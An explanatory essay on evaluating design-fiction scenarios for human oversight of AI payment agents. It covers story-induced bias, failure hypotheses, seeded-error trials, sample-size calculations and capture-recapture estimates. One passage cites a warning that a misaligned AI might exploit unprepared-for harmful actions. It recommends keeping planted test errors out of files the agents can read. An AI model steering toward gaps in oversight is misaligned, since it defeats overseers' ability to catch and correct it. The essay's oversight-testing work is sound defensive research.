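Telling people that an event is hypothetical doesn't remove the effect. *Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) describes an experiment in which participants read psychiatric patients' case histories and explained why a patient might later have done something, such as commit suicide or give to the Peace Corps. Participants knew that the event was invented, but still judged it more likely afterwards. In another experiment, explaining an invented theory still affected people's confidence in it a week later. Labeling a prototype as fictional prevents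 people from mistaking it for a product, but may not stop it from influencing their estimates.

Absorption in a story may add to this. In 2000 the psychologists Melanie Green and Timothy Brock published experiments on what they called transportation, the feeling of being absorbed in a story. One of their stories described a psychiatric patient killing a girl in a shopping mall. More absorbed readers held beliefs closer to those the story implied and noticed fewer false notes in it. Presenting the story as fact or fiction made little difference. Much of this evidence is correlational, so some readers may have become absorbed because they already shared the story's outlook. An oversight team should still be wary when participants praise a session as gripping, because absorbed participants may be less likely to question the scenario's assumptions.

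Yudkowsky warned about the same habit in a 2007 essay on generalising from fictional evidence. Screenwriters chose what happened in *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*, so the outcomes are not evidence of what is likely, yet people discussing AI would bring up the films almost as though they had recorded real events. Likewise, a story in which a clerk releases a forged invoice is not evidence that a real clerk would.

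The best-tested remedy is to explain more than one outcome. Earlier researchers had asked people to consider the opposite of what they had just explained, but Hirt and Markman found in three experiments that any plausible alternative could improve people's judgements, because it prompted them to think of further possibilities. Implausible alternatives worked less well. After writing about the clerk who releases the false bank change, the team should write about the same morning with other endings. The clerk might refuse the change, or leave it undecided so that it moves to the next day's queue. An implausible ending, such as the clerk instantly identifying the criminal, would probably help little.

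Writing several versions can also make people complacent. Litchfield and Fan (2007), in *Sequential and simultaneous multiple explanation*, gave participants a case about employees stealing from a burger chain and asked some of them for more than one explanation. These participants were more willing to delay a decision and look for information, which is the desired effect. But some of the evidence suggested that people with several good explanations could feel they didn't need more data. A team that has written four good endings may likewise mistake them for a study of the clerk's behaviour.

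### "It isn't a forecast"

Designers can reasonably reply that design fiction doesn't aim to predict. Pilling and colleagues cite Dunne and Raby's view that such work should prompt discussion, not show how things will be. Barnett and colleagues likewise describe scenarios as a way to think about uncertainty. Even Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and establish that an outcome is feasible, but they object to using them as the main way to estimate probabilities.

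The reply succeeds when a finding doesn't depend on how likely the story is. For example, the wholesaler had no rule for items the clerk didn't reach, and that gap was real whether or not the rest of the story could happen. The reply also succeeds when a story reveals a missing button or two conflicting rules, or adds a failure to a list to investigate later.

The reply fails once a company uses the results to set priorities, because deciding what to fix first requires judging likelihood. Suppose a wholesaler has a 2% chance each year of a fraud that would cost it £200,000, and also loses £150 a week to unnoticed duplicate payments. The expected annual cost is £4,000 for the fraud and £7,800 for the duplicates, so the company should fix the duplicates first. If a vivid story inflated the fraud estimate by the same factor as the invasion of Poland inflated the forecasters' estimate, the 2%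 would become 6.7%, the expected cost would appear to be £13,400, and the company would wrongly tackle the fraud first.

Stories can influence priorities even when nobody formally ranks the failures. A facilitator who opens the report with the most memorable scene suggests a priority, and so does a manager who picks three failures to test because the budget won't cover ten. Whatever the writers intended the stories to be for, a failure that no one wrote about, such as duplicate payments, will receive no attention.

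To avoid making predictions, a team can list its imagined failures alphabetically, describe each in one sentence without characters or motives, and leave the ranking to people who weren't in the session.

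## Turning story findings into tests, and judging the result

The team can make each story finding testable by rewriting it as a failure hypothesis, which states the conditions, the overseer, the signal the overseer will miss, and the minimum rate at which they will miss it. Listing each imagined failure in one plain sentence keeps drama out of the results but doesn't specify what to test. For example, no result could count against "Clerks release items unread when they are busy", because that is bound to be true of some clerk at some point.

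### Writing the hypothesis

In the overnight-agents example, the conditions might be 60 held items and 45 minutes. The overseer is an accounts clerk with at least a month in the job, and the signal is a changed bank account supported only by the agent's note. The rate is harder to choose and should be based on the consequences. At the food wholesaler, a clerk who releases more than one in eight of the harmful items lets more through than the automated check does, so one in eight is a sensible threshold. The team should set the threshold before seeing any results, because afterwards it is easy to choose one that the results pass.

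Some findings don't need a hypothesis. For example, when the rule for undecided items was missing, the company only had to choose a rule. Three other findings from the example do, and each needs a different kind of test.

| Finding | Failure hypothesis | Test | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided items move to the next day's queue | If the clerk spends a minute on each item, some held payments will wait a full working week within a month of launch | Calculation | The backlog stays below five mornings' work |
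| The handover note says to find two bad items and release the rest as a group | A clerk who has read the note and found two harmful items will release a third at least half the time | Seeded-error trial | Clerks release the third clearly less than half the time |
| Giving "duplicate" as the reason for a refusal avoids a phone call | Six months after launch, at least a fifth of refusals marked "duplicate" will have no duplicate invoice behind them | Monthly check of the records | The share stays below a fifth |

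At a minute per item, the backlog grows by 15 items a morning and reaches 225, or five mornings' work, after 15 mornings. If the clerk takes the oldest items first, a payment held the next day will wait a working week. At 50 seconds per item, the clerk clears 54 items a morning, and the backlog takes 45 mornings to reach five mornings' work. The hypothesis therefore depends on a difference of ten seconds per item, so the team should time some clerks before discussing anything else.

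For the trial, each clerk would work through 60 items, three of them harmful, with the third late in the queue. Half the clerks would get the handover note, and the other half would get a note that only explains the screen. Without the second group, the team couldn't tell whether the handover note did any harm, since clerks might release the third item anyway. The first two harmful items should be obvious, such as payments to a supplier that closed last year. Otherwise many clerks won't find both, and the trial won't test the hypothesis.

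In *Validity in Design Science*, Larsen, Lukyanenko and colleagues (2025) urge researchers to match each claim about a designed object with suitable evidence. They sort these claims into criterion, causal and context claims. For the handover note, these are roughly claims about how often clerks release the third item, whether the note causes them to release it, and whether the same would happen at the wholesaler. A trial with business students could support the causal claim without showing that the result would hold at the wholesaler.

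No trial of reasonable length can reproduce months of avoiding an annoying phone call, so the company has to watch for false reasons after release. An auditor could draw 50 refusals marked "duplicate" each month and look for the second invoice. Such habits spread in real products. In June 2026, according to Anthropic, the share of Claude Code's active command-line users with rules that skip permission prompts was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A one-session trial could not have measured that growth. The company should decide in advance what it will do if more than a fifth of the reasons are false, such as dropping the phone call. Before launch, it needs to make sure the system stores each refusal with its invoice number, or the auditor will have nothing to check.

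### Who should rate the failures

Few companies can test every hypothesis, so someone has to estimate which failures are likely and serious. The writers are a poor choice because they have spent days imagining these failures, which is enough to make them seem more likely, and they may want their own story to matter.

In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose having one group write scenarios of catastrophic AI risks and having insurance underwriters judge how likely and how costly those scenarios are.

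The US Treasury already does part of this for terrorism. It sends insurers an invented attack and asks what the attack would cost them. In one scenario, a car bomb explodes at 11:00 on a Tuesday at a named street corner in Atlanta, and the wind carries radioactive caesium about 10 kilometres to the north-east. Insurers then estimate their losses from property damage, interrupted business and injured workers. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) confirms that this year's request includes a new scenario, as every earlier one did. The Atlanta request doesn't ask how likely the bomb is. Carpenter and colleagues add that question and turn the exercise into a cycle:

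1. An agency writes a detailed narrative of one event that causes a loss.
2. Underwriters estimate how often such an event would happen and how much it would cost.
3. Meanwhile, the underwriters update their estimates for events that have really happened.
4. The agency combines the figures into an overall estimate of the risk.
5. The agency publishes the narrative and the estimate.
6. The agency writes another narrative, and the cycle repeats.

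In the paper's model, the expected yearly loss from one kind of event is its yearly frequency, λ, multiplied by its average cost, ξ. An analyst who doesn't write scenarios thinks of the event with probability π, and so underestimates the loss by (1 − π) × λ × ξ on average. Suppose underwriters expect a type of fraud to happen once in ten years and cost £60,000, which is £6,000 a year. An analyst with a one-in-four chance of thinking of it would include £1,500 on average and leave out £4,500.

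This result is partly built into the model, which measures the analyst's shortfall against the underwriters' estimate rather than the truth. The model also assumes that the underwriters' errors about costs average out to zero. Carpenter and colleagues consider what happens if the underwriters share the writers' alarm, and find that someone who ignored the story may then have the better estimate. So separating the writers from the underwriters helps only if the underwriters are more sceptical. That seems likely of people who price risks for a living, but the paper doesn't test it.

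Carpenter and colleagues also want detailed narratives, which are better suited to estimating cost than likelihood. An insurer needs to know the street corner to look up which buildings it covers there. But added details tend to make people, probably including underwriters, judge an event more likely. A team could avoid this by first giving raters only the failure hypothesis and asking how often the failure would happen, then giving them the full story and asking what it would cost.

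At the wholesaler, the raters might be an internal auditor and an accounts clerk from another company. Their list should include dull failures that nobody wrote a story about, along with a few whose frequency the company already knows from its records. If the raters are badly wrong about those few, the team has reason to distrust their other ratings. This check is useful because independent raters can still be inaccurate, as the disagreement among Farsight's raters showed.

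Publishing the estimates also carries a risk. Carpenter and colleagues warn that a misaligned AI system might favour harmful actions that people have not prepared for, and they suggest keeping some scenarios private. The payments team should at least keep its planted errors out of any files the agents can read.

### How many people a trial needs

Suppose the team wants to know whether clerks catch fewer harmful items late in the queue than early in it. The fall in Anthropic's trial, from about 17% to about 5%, is a reasonable size to look for. The team plants one harmful item per clerk and decides at random whether it comes early or late. The number of clerks needed in each group is

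n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ is 0.17, p₂ is 0.05 and p̄ is their average, 0.11. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so if position made no difference, about one trial in twenty would still appear to find one. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so if the fall is real, about four trials in five will detect it. The working is:

- 1.96 × √0.1958 = 0.867
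- 0.84 × √0.1886 = 0.365
- (0.867 + 0.365)² ÷ 0.12² = 105.4

Rounding up gives 106 clerks per group, or 212 in all. The team would expect about 18 catches in the early group and 5 in the late one.

Detecting smaller effects takes far more people. A fall from 17% to 11%, half the size of a fall from 17% to 5%, takes 524 clerks per group to detect. A trial with only 30 clerks per group would miss even the larger fall about two-thirds of the time, and a manager might mistake "no significant difference" for proof that clerks stay alert.

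Most companies can't find 212 clerks, but they can plant several items for each one. Each extra item adds less information than a new clerk would, because a careless clerk is likely to miss several. With ten items per clerk and a modest correlation of 0.1 between one clerk's results, the team needs 1.9 times as many items (1 + 9 × 0.1) as it would with one item per clerk. That comes to 202 items, or 21 clerks, per group.

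Refuting a failure hypothesis can take much less testing. If clerks released at least one in eight harmful items, the chance that 23 clerks in a row would each catch theirs would be under 5% (0.875²³ ≈ 0.046). So 23 catches in a row would refute the hypothesis at the usual 5% level, for clerks and items like those in the trial. A single miss among the 23 would leave the question open.

### Estimating what nobody has found

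A company that tests everything on its list will still want to know how many failures are missing from the list. Software inspectors have long used capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to count fish in a lake, to estimate how many defects remain. Ecologists mark the fish they catch, put them back, and later see how many of a second catch carry marks. Software inspectors treat each inspector's list of defects as a catch.

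Suppose red-teaming finds 20 oversight failures, design fiction finds 15, and 6 are on both lists. Red-teaming found 6 of the 15 failures that design fiction found, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all failures, the total is 50 (by the usual formula, 20 × 15 ÷ 6). The two methods together found 29 different failures, so 21 would remain unfound.

That figure is much less precise than it looks. Chapman's version of the formula, which corrects for small numbers, gives (21 × 16 ÷ 7) − 1 = 47, with a rough 95% interval from 27 to 67. Since 29 failures are already known, between 0 and 38 could remain undiscovered. The estimate also depends on what the team counts as the same failure. If a stricter reader accepts only four of the six matches, it rises from 50 to 75.

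More seriously, the formula assumes that a failure found by one method is no more or less likely to be found by the other. Imagine an interface with 40 failures, 20 in the software and 20 in the clerk's work. In one case, the red team finds 80% of the software failures and 10% of the clerk's, while the fiction does the reverse. In another, both methods find 80% of the software failures and 10% of the clerk's.

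| | Found by each method | Shared | Estimated total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The methods look in different places | 18 | About 3 | About 100 | 40 |
| The methods look in the same place | 18 | 13 | 25 | 40 |

If the two lists have nothing in common, the formula divides by zero and gives no estimate. It also can't count failures that neither method could find.

*"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes a real case of the first kind. An earlier study had counted citations by label and by name. An author needs to use only one of these, so the two lists overlapped little and the estimated total was too high.

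Nothing in the estimate shows when this happens. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested capture-recapture on AI agents' activity logs, where the true number of actions was known. Two of the logs tended to lose records in the same outages. Using only those two, the 95% interval contained the true number in just 10 of 277 usable runs, and the estimate was about 54 actions too low on average. Adding a record of what the agents had changed raised the number of runs whose interval contained the true number to 269. But in a simulation, losing a fifth more of the actions that this kind of record couldn't show cut the share of intervals containing the true number from about 95% to 19%, while the intervals barely widened. Theodoro concludes that people have to check the method's conditions by examining how the lists came about.

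That examination is discouraging for oversight, because a company uses both red-teaming and design fiction largely in the expectation that they will find different failures. The estimate becomes less accurate as the two methods' findings diverge, so a report should not give 50 as the number of failures in the interface.

Two fiction teams working separately from the same brief would come closer to meeting the assumption, though both may still find the same obvious failures. At best, their overlap would estimate how many failures fiction can find. Another option is to plant faults in the design. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) mentions research in which people put flaws into software to see what share the testers find. A payments team could hide ten faults in the specification, such as a stop button that doesn't apply to payments already in the queue. If the fiction team finds only three,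 it is probably missing many others of the same kind.

### A comparison that would settle the method's value

Judging a scenario exercise requires comparing its results with those of other methods, even when the results impress the people who ran it, as they often do. *Violet Teaming in Practice* (Batalis, Connors and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop in which groups of four or five experts proposed an imaginary AI system for detecting disease outbreaks, worked out how to misuse it, and then planned how to introduce it safely. The groups concluded that the system would be little help in designing a pathogen, but that an attacker might flood it with false alarms to hide a real outbreak. One group's remedy for a faked laboratory result was to telephone the laboratory. These are good ideas, but no other group studied the same system using another method, so nobody knows whether a red team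 or an hour with a checklist would have produced them too. Batalis and colleagues say that their observations are not a systematic evaluation and that the approach needs more evidence.

In a fair comparison of design fiction and red-teaming, teams using either method would get the same interface, frozen at one version of its specification, and the same budget, including time with working clerks. The red teams' brief would cover the overseer as well as the model. Several teams should use each method, because with only one team each, a talented red-teamer could decide the result. Six teams per method, with 40 hours per team, would be a reasonable start. The teams must not talk to one another, and the organisers should assign people to methods at random where skills allow.

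Each team would submit its findings as failure hypotheses on a standard form, without characters, plot or attack scripts. Two people who don't know which team wrote which form would then merge the duplicates, using a rule agreed beforehand. If they knew, someone who favours fiction might treat two descriptions of the same failure as different and wrongly credit fiction with a unique discovery.

Next, other people who also don't know where the hypotheses came from would test them. If there are too many, they could test a random sample from each method. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) examines when attack success rates in red-teaming can count as measurements of a system's safety. Raw counts of findings raise a similar problem, since a team can lengthen its list by splitting one failure into five or including far-fetched ones. The result that matters is the number and severity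 of confirmed failures that only one method found.

Even that number needs a baseline, because a second red team would also find something the first had missed. The organisers should compare the average number of confirmed failures that a second red team and a fiction team each add to the first red team's list. If the second red team adds three and the fiction team adds five of similar severity, fiction is the better use of the next 40 hours, even if the fiction team found fewer failures overall. If the fiction team adds only one, the company should hire more red-teamers.

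This design can't fairly score fiction where it is most useful, which is in finding failures that depend on a workplace that doesn't exist yet. Nobody can confirm those failures in a trial. The organisers should list them separately, because counting them as false would penalise fiction for its most useful findings and counting them as true would reward invention. They should then check them if the workplace ever comes about.

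Twelve teams are too many for most companies, so this is a job for a research institute or a group of firms. One company can still keep its teams apart, merge their findings blind, and record which team found each confirmed failure.

### Which standard fits a safety claim

Someone judging a finished report may have only a story and an account of some sessions, with no trial results. Baumer, Blythe and Tanenbaum (2020), in *Evaluating Design Fiction*, argue that no single standard suits all such work. They illustrate this with five invented reviews of an imaginary paper, each applying the standards of a different tradition. One reviewer rejects the paper's design fictions as preposterous or half-baked. Another complains that they lack characters, plot and attention to race, gender and class. A third wants the authors to build and test prototypes, and a fourth asks why nobody took the concepts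 back to the participants. The fifth is delighted and only wants clearer advice on what to build.

Baumer and colleagues conclude that reviewers should judge a design fiction by the kind of knowledge it claims to offer. If it is meant to show what participants hope or fear, reviewers should ask how informative people's reactions are, and the quality of the writing matters little. If it is a thought experiment, they should ask whether it reveals hidden beliefs, not what a real experiment would have found. But Baumer and colleagues still see limits on what a design fiction can claim, noting that speculative methods can't support claims to certainty.

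Their argument works well for oversight as long as the judge applies it to each claim separately. A single report may contain a thought experiment, a small user study and a safety claim. The safety claim should be tested as strictly as it would be outside a design fiction.

| Claim | What the judge should ask for |
|---|---|
| "The specification has no rule for undecided items" | The specification |
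| "Three of the four clerks expected the stop button to recall payments" | Who the clerks were, what the facilitator told them, and their own words |
| "Clerks might pass shortcuts on in handover notes" | A believable reason, and a clear label saying that nobody has tested it |
| "Clerks release at least half of all unsupported bank changes" | A seeded-error trial with enough people |
| "The clerk can reliably stop harmful payments" | Trials under the working conditions the claim covers, attacks on the system, and monitoring after release |

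The last claim is a safety claim, so it should meet the standard engineers would apply to the bridge. The company has to state how often the overseer must succeed and under what conditions, then provide measurements that support the claim. A story can help the company choose the conditions, but it can't provide the measurements.

### Writing the report

Both of the following paragraphs are invented. They describe the same sessions, in which four clerks used a prototype of the wholesaler's screen.

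> **Invented example of an overclaiming paragraph.** Our design fiction revealed a critical flaw that red-teaming had missed. Clerks overwhelmingly trusted the agent's notes and released fraudulent payments. After we redesigned the screen, participants caught every fraud, confirming that the system is ready for safe deployment.

> **Invented example of a sound paragraph**
>
> Four clerks from three companies each worked through 26 held items on a prototype. Three released a planted change of bank details supported only by the agent's note. Four people are too few to estimate a rate. We then added the supplier's old account number to the screen, and all four caught a second planted change, but by then they knew we were planting errors. The red team's brief did not cover the clerk's work, so we cannot say whether the red team would have found this problem. We hypothesize that clerks with 45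 seconds per item will release at least one in eight such changes, but we have not tested this.

The first paragraph contains no numbers. It uses "overwhelmingly" to describe three people, and "missed" suggests that the red team looked at the clerk's work and found nothing. Its last sentence is the worst, because even if the clerks hadn't known about the planted errors, catching all four would be compatible with a miss rate of up to 53% (1 − 0.05^¼). The second paragraph is less exciting, but a manager can act on it by paying for the trial or by keeping the old account number on the screen, which costs little.

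The team should also report how many stories it wrote and discarded, who chose the ones it kept, and who rated the failures. It should list the hypotheses that tests refuted as well as those they confirmed, because readers who see three confirmed failures will judge the method differently if they know the team tested thirty hypotheses.

A team may also report that nothing went wrong in its story. This is not evidence of safety, because the writer decided that nothing would fail. If the clerk in the story catches the forged invoice, that does not show that a real clerk would.

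Sessions in which real clerks find no problems are slightly different, because the clerks could have found some. Finding none is still weak evidence that the interface works, and how much it counts depends on how good the clerks are at noticing faults. If the team hid ten faults in the prototype and the clerks found nine of them, their failure to find any others is mildly reassuring about faults of that kind. If they found only two, the company has learned almost nothing about the interface.
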